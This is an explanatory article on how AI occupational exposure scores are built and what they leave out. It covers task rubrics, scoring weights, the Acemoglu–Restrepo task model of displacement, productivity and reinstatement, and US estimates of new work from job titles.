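# What AI exposure scores leave out: new tasks, reorganised work and productivity gains

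## What an AI exposure score measures and what it holds fixed

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers build one by listing an occupation's tasks, judging each against what AI systems can do, and averaging the judgements. Translators, for example, score high, while stonemasons score zero. The OECD, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Monetary Fund rely on such scores to describe which workers AI may affect, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026).

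AI exposure scores hold today's tasks, job boundaries, output and prices fixed, but AI can change all four. Whether an occupation with a high score ends up with fewer jobs, different jobs or more jobs depends on those changes, which the scores don't measure.

### Tasks, occupations and the database behind the scores

A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service and that either a person or a machine can do. Researchers who score exposure treat an occupation as a list of tasks, which most of them take from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Release 31.0, from August 2026, covers 1,016 occupations and contains 18,838 task statements.

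Each entry in O*NET's *Task Statements* is a sentence about one occupation. The sample entries describe the work of survey researchers, whose tasks include consulting clients about what a survey needs, monitoring its progress with response-rate calculations, and presenting the results in tables and graphs. The ratings for those entries come from 25 or 26 occupational experts. A task counts as "core" if its relevance to the occupation is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3. All other tasks are "supplemental".

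The task list does change. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August release included new task ratings for 205 occupations and added or updated "emerging tasks" for 49. The 338 emerging tasks are new or revised statements that the database's staff propose for future data collection. An earlier release added emerging tasks involving drones to 55 occupations. But a score uses one edition of the list, and every edition lags behind the work it describes. The database also has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labour goes into building AI systems, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues point out in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026).

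### How *GPTs are GPTs* labels a task

The exposure scores that other studies reuse most come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It counts a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. "No loss of quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The paper assumes a worker with average expertise and a laptop.

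Raters then give each task one of these labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model does not halve the time, or the quality drops. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction also go here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model halves the time on its own, through a chat window. Translating a text or summarising a document of medium length would qualify.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone falls short, but it is easy to imagine a program built on it that would halve the time, such as one that searches a company's own files.

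A further label, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities. Eloundou and co-authors merge it with E2 in their analysis.

The rubric's worked examples show how much judgement this takes. The rubric rates repairing equipment after a failed inspection E0 because more than half of the task requires using one's hands. It rates negotiating a contract E2 because each side could feed its position to a model, although many people would first have to accept the tool. Prescribing medication as an allergist is also E2, even though the explanation says a human must still make the final decision. A task can therefore count as exposed even when nobody expects a machine to take it over.

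People and an early version of GPT-4 applied the rubric separately. The authors labelled activities that plainly needed physical work, and annotators with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models labelled most of the rest. GPT-4 labelled every task. On the paper's main measure, the human and GPT-4 labels matched 65.6% of the time.

The rubric also assumes the AI capabilities of a particular time. The model it describes can handle about 2,000 words of text and has no facts from the past year, so looking up current information on the internet counted as E2. When Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the definitions in 2026, they assumed a chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software unaided. A task that depends on looking things up can therefore move from E2 to E1 even if the job hasn't changed.

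### From task labels to an occupation's score

The occupation's score is a weighted sum of its task scores:

S = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here n is the number of tasks in the occupation, e is a task's score and w is its weight. An E0 task scores 0 and an E1 task scores 1, but the score for an E2 task has to be chosen. Eloundou and colleagues report results for three values: 0 (α), which they treat as a lower bound; 0.5 (β), their main measure; and 1 (ζ), an upper bound. They count E2 tasks as half because building the extra software takes investment. That is a reasonable argument for a partial score, but it does not justify 0.5 over other fractions, and Mouchel and colleagues call the E2 value "a choice that no data can settle".

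In a job with ten equally weighted tasks, each task has a weight of 0.1. If four tasks are exposed and all four are E1, the score is 4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. If two are E1 and two are E2, the score is 0.2 under α, 0.3 under β and 0.4 under ζ.

The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and co-authors usually give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If six of the ten tasks are core and four are supplemental, each core task has a weight of 2/16 and each supplemental task 1/16. Four E1 tasks then produce a score of 0.5 if they are all core and 0.25 if they are all supplemental. Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by estimates of the time workers spend on them, which would give another score.

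A score of 0.4 could mean that AI saves a fifth of a worker's time, not that it can do 40% of the job. Suppose the weights are shares of working time, the week has 40 hours, and all four tasks are E1. The worker spends 16 hours on exposed tasks, and halving that time frees eight hours. The true saving could be larger, since half is the minimum for the label, but Eloundou and co-authors guessed that savings in practice would fall below their estimates.

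The headline results depend very heavily on how much credit E2 gets. *GPTs are GPTs*, in the version published in *Science* in 2024, estimates that about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. Both figures are now out of date because they describe the models of early 2023, but current work is still sensitive to the credit for E2. With E2 at one half, the 2026 index that Mouchel and colleagues calibrate to records of AI use counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark does, and with E2 at zero it counts more.

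Exposure scores also depend on the time-saving threshold and the rater. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, set the threshold at 25% and used workers' own reports of what their jobs involve. They found some exposure in 94% of UK jobs, a score above 0.5 in only 13%, and full exposure in none. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which Yin and co-authors gave the 2023 rubric to three newer AI models and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6. Reporting a single score to two decimal places therefore suggests more precision than this method has.

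### Other ways to build a score

Earlier researchers used different methods, which del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues compare in *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed whole occupations. They asked AI experts to label some occupations as automatable or not within roughly two decades, then trained a statistical classifier on those labels to classify the rest. This method misses the variety of tasks within an occupation, and Henseke and colleagues note that it substantially overestimates what machines could take over.

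Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had crowd workers rate how relevant areas of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, are to human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score then depends on how much it uses each ability. Michael Webb used patents instead. He extracted verb–noun pairs, such as "diagnose, disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in task descriptions. His method stays close to what inventors have built, but it can miss meaning that a word pair does not capture.

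The ILO's index is meant for use across countries and relies on an international classification of occupations. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues explain in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) that the ILO's researchers began the 2025 edition with 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data. The researchers collected judgements from 1,640 workers on a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to predict scores for the remaining tasks. According to a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025) in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about a quarter of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest category.

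These methods give different results on whether well-paid or badly paid work is more exposed. The table gives each measure's correlation with median wages across US occupations, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated it, and one occupation from each measure's top five.

| Measure | What it starts from | Correlation with wages | Among the most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert judgements on whole occupations | −0.56 | Telemarketers |
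| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Human abilities | 0.54 | Genetic counsellors |
| Webb | Patent titles | 0.27 | Astronomers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Time saved on tasks | 0.42 | Survey researchers |
| ILO, 2023 edition | AI ratings of tasks | 0.28 | Data entry keyers |

The relationship between exposure and pay changed sign partly because the technology changed. Frey and Osborne wrote before generative AI and treated creative and social intelligence as barriers to automation. Later measures agree that exposure rises with pay, but most of them draw on the same American database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares exposure with working conditions, notes the same limitation in its own comparisons.

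### Exposure, adoption, displacement and job loss

In everyday use, "exposed" suggests danger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas observes that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing. His example is a dashboard by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that ranked occupations by exposure. People quickly shared it on social media as a forecast of job losses, although Karpathy had built it in a weekend from an AI model's ratings of how digital each job is.

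Exposure is different from adoption, displacement and job loss. Exposure means that AI could technically do a task or speed it up. Adoption is actual use, which also depends on cost, regulation, trust and habit. Displacement is a fall in the demand for labour because capital, including software, has taken over tasks that people did. Job loss is a fall in the number of people employed, and displacement does not always lead to it.

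The ten-task job illustrates the gaps between them. Its exposure is 0.4 even before its employer adopts any AI. The employer might then adopt AI for two of the four exposed tasks and leave the other two alone because a client objects or the software costs too much. In the first task with AI, the worker drafts faster but still does the task. The software displaces the worker only in the second, where it does the whole task. Whether anyone loses a job then depends on what the employer does with the freed time. Eloundou and colleagues state explicitly that their measure does not distinguish between AI that assists labour and AI that displaces it.

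### What the score holds fixed

Suppose ten people hold this job at one firm, and the firm uses AI on all four exposed tasks. Together they work 400 hours a week, 160 of them on exposed tasks. Halving those 160 hours frees 80, the equivalent of two full-time posts. Concluding that two people will lose their jobs means assuming that four things stay fixed.

- The task list: this leaves out new tasks in which people have the advantage, and with them the rise in labour demand that economists call the reinstatement effect.
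- Job boundaries: this leaves out reorganisation, in which the firm moves tasks between workers, reorders the steps or drops some of them.
- The quantity of output: this leaves out the productivity effect, the rise in labour demand that comes from cheaper production and higher output.
- Prices, including wages: this leaves out any change in what the remaining human tasks are worth once the tasks around them have become cheap.

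The effects that the score leaves out could raise or lower the number of workers the firm needs. It will need more than eight people if its sales grow by half, but it may need fewer if it redesigns the workflow from scratch.

The 2025 review lists five limitations that apply to every exposure measure, the first two of which largely overlap. First, the measures describe an "existing, unaltered work process". Technologies with large effects usually change the process itself, so a score may refer to a task that will no longer exist. For example, a language model cannot carry paper invoices between offices, so a clerk's task of doing so scores zero. If the firm switches to electronic invoices, the task disappears even though no machine has taken it over, and the clerk would have been wrong to find the low score reassuring. Second, the measures are not linked to wages, profits, investment costs,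 prices or productivity, and they assume a fixed technical relationship between tasks and technology.

The other three limitations apply even if the work process does not change. A score does not estimate how likely adoption is. It is based on opinions, from experts or AI models, about what AI can do now or soon. Researchers also have no agreed interpretation of it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that a high score might mean that the occupation disappears, that it changes, or that the worker must retrain. This lack of agreement seems the most damaging of the three for policy, because a government would respond differently to each outcome.

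Many of these warnings appear in the original 2023 paper. The researchers made no prediction about when firms would adopt the technology, called their 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and acknowledged that their annotators did not come from a wide range of occupations. They noted the curious result that barbers have reasonably high exposure when the weights do not reflect each task's importance. They also expected some of the technology's potential to come through new types of work, which their measure could not capture. Their deepest doubt was whether a list of tasks adequately describes work, since some tasks must precede others and competent performance may require skills that no list mentions. They wrote that if occupations do not really break down into tasks, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

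That concession goes further than the evidence requires. A task list can be an adequate guide to where AI could be useful even if it poorly predicts how a job will change.

### What the scores are good for

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation, describes exposure scores as "a useful map of technical applicability". The scores cover hundreds of occupations by one method, and researchers can produce them before there is much adoption to observe. They also help researchers decide which occupations to study. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, for example, used the 2023 scores to choose occupations for their study of AI chatbots in Danish workplaces. Newer measures based on records of AI use add information about adoption, but each depends on who uses a particular product.

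People in jobs with higher exposure scores are more likely to report using AI, as we would expect if the score is valid. In the British survey data of Henseke and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in a job's score raises the predicted probability that the worker reports using AI by 12 percentage points. Older exposure measures added nothing statistically significant once the new score was in the model. This is a fairly demanding test because it compares individual jobs and checks the score against other measures.

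Countries with higher exposure scores also use more AI, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Murugan and colleagues averaged the ILO's occupation scores over the workforces of 141 countries, and the results ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A national average 0.10 higher is associated with twelve times as much use of the chatbot Claude per working-age person. However, the share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91% of the variation in national exposure, and national income on its own accounts for 77%. The national score is therefore close to a measure of the share of white-collar workers, and richer countries have other reasons to use more AI.

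## How automation, productivity and new tasks together set the demand for labour

The displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects can all act on the demand for labour at once. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out a model that adds them up and applied it to seventy years of US data.

### The task model

Making anything takes a range of tasks. A shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. In the task model, people do some of these tasks and capital, which includes machines and software, does the rest.

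Acemoglu and Restrepo place tasks along a line from N − 1 to N. Those at which people have the greatest advantage over capital are at the top. Capital can do any task up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks above it. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms take up new tasks immediately, and that capital is cheaper than labour wherever it can do the task, so firms always use it there.

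Automation raises I, and creating new tasks for people raises N. Because the line is always 1 long, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom that capital was doing. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the internet as an example of a technology with both effects. The internet probably lowered demand for corporate librarians, but it created work for web page designers and search engine optimisers.

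Total output, Y, combines the amounts y(z) of every task z on the line:

Y = [∫ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz]^(σ/(σ−1)), with z running from N − 1 to N

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements: extra weaving is of little use without yarn. Once firms have assigned each task to people or to capital, the same output can be written in terms of labour and capital alone:

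Y = Π × [Γ^(1/σ) × ℓ^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) × k^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here ℓ and k are the quantities of labour and capital, each multiplied by its general productivity. Π is a productivity term that rises when firms move tasks to whichever of labour or capital does them more cheaply. Γ is the task content of production, the share of tasks that labour does, adjusted for how productive labour and capital are in them. Economists have long used production functions of this form, but with fixed weights in place of Γ and 1 − Γ. With fixed weights, technology can make labour or capital more productive but cannot move tasks from one to the other.

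Γ equals a / (a + b), where a is the sum, over all the tasks labour does, of its productivity in each task raised to the power σ − 1, and b is the same sum for capital in its own tasks. If σ is 1, the power is 0 and every productivity counts as 1, so Γ is the length of labour's part of the line, N − I.

The labour share, s, is the part of value added that goes to workers:

s = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (r/w)^(1−σ)]

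In this equation, w is the wage divided by the general productivity of labour, and r is the cost of capital divided by the general productivity of capital. The labour share can therefore change only if the relative cost of labour and capital changes, which economists call the substitution effect, or if the task content changes. When σ is 1, the cost term drops out and the labour share equals N − I.

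Automation lowers the labour share of the firms and industries that adopt it, whatever the value of σ. Restrepo's (2023) literature review, *Automation*, explains why this holds even when tasks are complements. In that case, the newly automated tasks become cheaper and make up a smaller part of total costs, which softens the fall in the labour share but can't reverse it.

### From the labour share to the demand for labour

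Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour:

Wage bill = value added × labour share

A higher wage bill can mean more jobs, higher wages or both. The split depends on how readily people supply more labour and how well the labour market works, and the 2019 model does not determine it.

For small changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its parts. The wage bill therefore grows by the growth of value added plus the growth of the labour share. Automation raises value added, which is the productivity effect, and lowers the labour share, which is the displacement effect:

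Effect of automation = productivity effect + displacement effect

The displacement effect is negative, so the sum can have either sign. New tasks raise value added too, because people do them more cheaply than capital did the old tasks that they replace. They also raise the labour share, which is the reinstatement effect:

Effect of new tasks = productivity effect + reinstatement effect

Both terms are positive here, so in this model new tasks always raise the demand for labour.

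Suppose that σ = 1, N = 1 and I = 0.4, and that output is worth 100. People do 0.6 of the tasks and receive 60. Firms then automate another tenth of the tasks, and people later gain an equal range of new ones.

| Stage | Tasks on the line | Capital's part | Labour's part | Labour share | Output that gives a wage bill of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (N = 1, I = 0.4) | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 100 |
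| After automation (N = 1, I = 0.5) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 120 |
| After new tasks (N = 1.1, I = 0.5) | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 100 |

Automating a tenth of the tasks cuts the labour share from 60% to 50%, so output has to rise by 20% to keep the wage bill unchanged. With the amounts of capital and labour fixed, the gain in output depends on how much less the newly automated tasks cost when done by capital instead of labour. For a gain as large as 20%, capital would have to do them for about a sixth of the cost of labour.

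The new tasks bring the labour share back to 60% without any such requirement, but only because each one replaces an old task that capital did. Acemoglu and Restrepo also give a version in which the line runs from 0 to N and new tasks add to the old ones. There, raising N to 1.1 brings the labour share back to only about 55% (0.6 divided by 1.1), and N has to reach 1.25 to restore 60%. Each effect has the same direction in both versions, but the quantity of new tasks needed to offset a given amount of automation differs.

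*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds new tasks of this kind to a simulation of an economy with advanced AI. The labour share falls while AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and at about 60% if they balance automation. How strongly new tasks balance automation is an assumption of the simulation, so the two figures are not forecasts, but they show how much the labour share depends on new tasks.

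### So-so automation

In the task model, automation that is only slightly better than the people it replaces is a greater threat to workers than the most capable technologies are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It displaces workers just as completely, but it saves little money, so its productivity effect is small. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human representatives even though most people consider it poor.

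In the example above, suppose capital does the newly automated tenth of the tasks 30% more cheaply than labour did. Output then rises by roughly 3%, far short of the 20% needed, and the wage bill falls from 60 to about 52.

Automating tasks also saves more where workers are scarce and expensive, which makes the productivity effect larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing rapidly, than in the United States. In their research on American industrial robots, demand for labour was lower in the local labour markets most exposed to robots, which implies that displacement outweighed the productivity gain there.

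Restrepo reports that firms adopting automation usually increase their sales and employment relative to competitors. The task model predicts this, since lower costs let a firm win business from its rivals. Employment across the industry can still fall.

The fall from 60 to 52 also depends on the assumption that the amount of capital is fixed. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a later and more general account of the model, assumes instead that firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost. If markets are also competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, automation always raises the average wage. The wage rises of each group of workers, weighted by the group's share of total income, add up to the gain in productivity. A 30% saving on a tenth of the tasks raises productivity by about 3%. Since labour starts with 60% of income, the average wage rises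 by about 5% (3 divided by 0.6), even though the labour share falls.

The same so-so technology can therefore lower or raise total demand for labour, depending on how much the capital stock can grow in response. This makes a fall more plausible in the first years after firms adopt a technology than over decades. Even with unlimited capital, though, a technology that cuts costs only slightly can leave displaced workers worse off, because the rise in the average wage may go entirely to other workers.

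### Where an exposure score fits in

In this model, an exposure score at most indicates where the threshold I could rise. The threshold moves only when capital does a task and costs less than labour. Scores also contain no estimate of N, the savings from automation or the supply of capital, and without these we cannot tell whether the sums above are positive or negative.

The threshold does not move when AI only speeds up a task that a person still does. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of technology, one that makes workers more productive in some of their existing tasks, and give a better drill as an example.

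Tools that make workers more productive at their existing tasks can lower those workers' wages. If tasks are complements, customers do not want much more of a task when it becomes cheaper. The workers produce more of it, but its price falls by a larger percentage than output rises, so each hour of their work earns less. Most of the benefit goes to other workers, whose tasks become relatively more valuable. New tasks have a different effect because they let the same workers spread their hours over more activities. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues warn against calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting".

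Labour demand also depends on how the exposed tasks are distributed. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compare the automatic telephone exchange, which sharply reduced the demand for operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The tool gives economists more time for other tasks, which can reduce or even reverse the fall in labour demand.

Task-level exposure is still informative. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured the exposure of tasks to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023 and found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. A rise in I would have this effect. But demand for the workers who do these tasks can hold steady or rise even when demand for the tasks falls, and the paper's model separates the direct replacement of labour from the shift of labour to other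 work.

### The US record from 1947 to 2017

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to break down growth in the US wage bill per person by source. They measured the productivity effect as growth in GDP per person, so it includes growth from every cause, not just automation.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | 2.4% | 1.54% |
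| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | 0.47% | 0.35% |

Two further sources, the movement of activity between industries and the substitution effect, were small in both periods.

In the first four decades, displacement was substantial, but reinstatement offset it almost exactly, and the wage bill grew about as fast as the economy. After 1987, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement. The difference of 0.35% a year added up to a loss of about 10% of labour demand by 2017. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labour demand by about 1.1% a year, or roughly 30% over the same period.

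Slower growth in output explains more of the change in these figures than automation outpacing new tasks, although the latter is often given as the explanation. Growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods. The productivity effect accounts for 0.86 points of this and the worsening balance between displacement and reinstatement for 0.34. The two causes may be linked, since new tasks also raise productivity.

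So-so automation is one possible explanation for why more automation came with weaker productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that American firms had growing incentives to automate even where the savings were small, partly because the tax system subsidises equipment and taxes employment. They offer this as an idea to investigate, and the decomposition does not test it.

### How displacement and reinstatement are estimated

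Nobody observed the displacement and reinstatement effects directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from the labour shares of 43 industries in the earlier period and 61 in the later one. In the model, only relative costs and task content can change an industry's labour share. They therefore estimated how much of each change relative costs would explain and attributed the rest to task content:

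Change in task content = change in labour share − substitution effect

Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 57% over five years, a fall of about 5%. Over the same period, wages rise by 5% relative to the cost of capital, after adjusting for productivity. With σ at 0.8, the study's main value, this rise in wages should have increased the labour share by about 0.4%. The unexplained fall is then about 5.5%, or 1.1% a year, and it counts as displacement. An unexplained rise would have counted as reinstatement. For the national figures, the researchers averaged these changes over five-year windows and weighted each industry by its share of the wage bill.

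This method has to assume that an industry either automates or creates new tasks within a five-year window, but not both. If automation lowers an industry's labour share by 2% while new tasks raise it by 1.5%, the method records displacement of 0.5% and no reinstatement. The published figures for displacement and reinstatement are therefore lower bounds when industries do both at once, as they surely often do. The net figure is unaffected, so the net loss of 0.35% a year after 1987 is more reliable than the 0.70% displacement and 0.35% reinstatement used to calculate it.

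The net figure has its own weakness, because anything else that lowers the labour share also ends up in the unexplained part. If firms gain the power to charge higher markups, more income goes to profits and the method wrongly counts the change as automation. Employers' growing power over wages could have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both possibilities but leave them to later work. Offshoring also moves tasks away from American workers, and they found that it affects their measure. But it affected different industries from automation, and controlling for it changed their results little.

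Errors in the assumed parameters seem less worrying. The results change little with other reasonable values of σ, with other assumptions about productivity growth, or when the data include the self-employed. The researchers also tested whether productivity growth in labour or capital could explain the changes in labour shares without any change in task content. It would have had to be several times larger than the growth the United States has seen since the 1940s. This is good evidence that something other than ordinary productivity growth contributed to the changes, but it does not rule out markups.

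Comparing the inferred changes in task content with measures of automation and new tasks in each industry gives more direct support. Task content moved against labour in industries with more robots, more routine jobs, and more firms that used automation technologies. It moved towards labour in industries whose occupations had more new job titles or more of the "emerging tasks" that O*NET records, and in those where the variety of occupations grew. These relationships all run in the direction the model predicts, but each measure alone explains only 8% to 18% of the differences between industries, and the relationship with routine jobs is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after controlling for manufacturing. The inferred changes do seem to include the effects of automation and new tasks, but these comparisons can't rule out a large role for other factors.

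Acemoglu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring automation more directly. They use each industry's adoption of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software to predict the fall in its labour share, and count only the predicted part as automation. These three technologies account for about half of the differences between industries in that fall. They measure new tasks using new job titles. On these measures, American workers on average lost 19% of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 and gained 22% from new tasks.

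The loss is close to what the earlier estimates imply, since 0.70% a year for 30 years comes to 21%. The gain is about twice the 10% or so that 0.35% a year would give. Some of this gap is expected, because the earlier method cancels out new tasks in any industry that is automating faster. The new measure also assumes that every new job title represents the same amount of new work, which is unlikely. The claim that automation took over many tasks after 1980 therefore has better support than the claim that few new tasks appeared.

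### Which workers gain and lose

The 2019 model has only one kind of worker, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues divide the American workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether people were born in the United States. Separating the groups matters because the productivity effect benefits everyone to some degree, while displacement falls on the people whose tasks are automated.

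Workers without a college degree lost 20% to 30% of their tasks to automation from 1980 to 2016. Graduates lost few tasks and gained more of the new ones. When a group lost 10% of its tasks, its wages fell by about 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by about 8%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by about 8.5% and its hours rose by 26%.

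These comparisons between groups leave out any gain or loss that all workers shared. They also leave out what the researchers call ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for tasks that other groups used to do, pushing down those groups' wages and spreading the loss. The researchers estimated the whole model to include both, and found that automation lowered the wages of workers with only a high school diploma by 4.3%. Without the ripple effects, the fall would have been 10.1%. College graduates gained 17.6% from the same automation.

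| Source of change, 1980–2016 | Effect on the average wage | Share of the differences in wage growth between groups that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 4.4% | 55% |
| New tasks | 7.1% | 9% |
| Other productivity growth within industries | 15.4% | 7% |
| Markups | −3.9% | 1% |

Automation thus changed the distribution of wages far more than it raised wages overall. An exposure score can help identify the groups at risk, but how much a group loses depends on the savings from automation and on where else its members can find work.

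The figures for average wages rest on the bold assumption that the cost saving from automation is 30% in every industry. The researchers based this on estimates for industrial robots in manufacturing. They had no direct estimate of the gain from new tasks, so they used 30% for that too, "for symmetry". Markups have only a small effect on differences between groups, but they could still lower the labour share considerably, because they affect all the workers in an industry alike.

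Acemoglu and colleagues report two results that their model does not explain. First, the American workforce became much better educated after 1980, which should have reduced the wage advantage of graduates, but that advantage grew. Demand for graduates must therefore have risen very strongly, and about 82% of this shift remains unexplained. Second, employment responds more to automation than the model predicts. With standard estimates of how people adjust their hours to pay, losing 10% of tasks should reduce a group's hours by at most 5%, but most of the estimated reductions are well above that. The researchers suspect that both discrepancies arise because the model assumes competitive labour markets. If some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, they can lose that premium as well as their tasks when jobs are automated, and employers have an extra reason to automate those jobs even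 when the machines are barely better.

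## New work: what counts, where it comes from and how much there is

Nobody keeps a register of tasks, so economists look for new tasks in job titles. They count employment as new work if the job title was missing from earlier editions of an official occupation list. This is the most direct measure of the reinstatement effect so far. By this measure, people keep moving into new specialties, but estimates of how many vary widely.

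### What counts as new

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its staff then assign each answer to an occupation, using an index of about 35,000 job titles. If they repeatedly see a description that fits no title, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. New titles included "airplane designer" and "tattooer" in the 1950 edition, and "cybersecurity analyst" and "drama therapist" in the 2018 edition.

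Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, define new work as newly introduced tasks or job categories that require specialised human expertise. Some titles test this definition:

- "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000. People had looked after nails long before that, but the market had grown until nail care was a trade of its own. The title counts as new work, although it is a weak example of a new task.
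- "Solar photovoltaic electrician" entered in 2018. The trade is old, but the knowledge needed to install solar panels is new. This is much closer to what the task model means by a new task.
- "Software applications developer" does not count, because the index already had "software developer". Only the wording changed.

Autor and colleagues applied the definition by using text-matching software to compare successive editions of the index, then checking the results by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialisation, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement. The difference between new and existing work is sometimes slight. For example, their list treats "computer applications developer" as new in 2000.

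The date a job title enters the index shows when the job became common, which can be long after it began. "Sommelier" entered only in 2010. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before "airplane designer" entered the index.

A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) cites research on newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 that found much of the shift from routine to analytical and interactive work happened within job titles. Counting titles can therefore overstate new tasks in some jobs and understate them in others.

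### From titles to employment

The method comes from Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009; journal version 2011). Lin studied where workers adapt to new technology and found more new work in cities that already had many graduates and a wide variety of industries.

Lin compared the 1965, 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (the predecessor of O*NET) and the 1990 and 2000 editions of the Census index. Lin used official conversion tables to help remove titles that had only changed name or code. In the 1991 edition, 310 titles looked new but were not, which left 830 new titles out of 12,741.

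Public census data give each worker's broad occupation but not the exact title. Lin therefore estimated employment in new work from the share of titles that were new:

New work in an occupation = (new titles ÷ all titles) × employment in the occupation

If an occupation has 200 titles, 10 of them new, and employs 40,000 people, the estimate for new work is 5% of 40,000, or 2,000 people. This assumes that new and old titles have the same average number of workers.

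By this method, Lin estimated that 8.5% of workers were in new work in 1980, 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000. The drop in 2000 is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the source changed and the intervals between editions differed.

Lin checked the assumption against a 1971 survey that recorded workers' exact titles. Across occupations, the share of titles that were new explained 64% of the variation in the share of workers who held new titles. This supports using the method to compare occupations or cities, but is weaker evidence for its estimate of the overall level of new work, partly because the survey captured fewer than a third of the titles.

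Autor and colleagues extended the approach to Census indexes from 1930 to 2018. They estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

### Why the estimates range from 18% to 60%

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, the same economists (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) measured new work more directly, using confidential survey records of workers' own job descriptions. They matched each of about 18 million descriptions from 2011–2023 to the closest title in the index within the same occupation. By this measure, 18.3% of workers had job titles added to the index since 1970.

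Roughly 27 points of the gap between 60% and 18.3% come from the starting date, since the lower figure leaves out everything added between 1940 and 1970. The other 14 or 15 points come from the method. This split is based on the 32.8% that Autor and colleagues got when they applied the older title-share method to the post-1970 titles.

The title-share method goes wrong by very different amounts in different occupations.

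| Occupation group | Share of titles added since 1970 | Share of workers in those titles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

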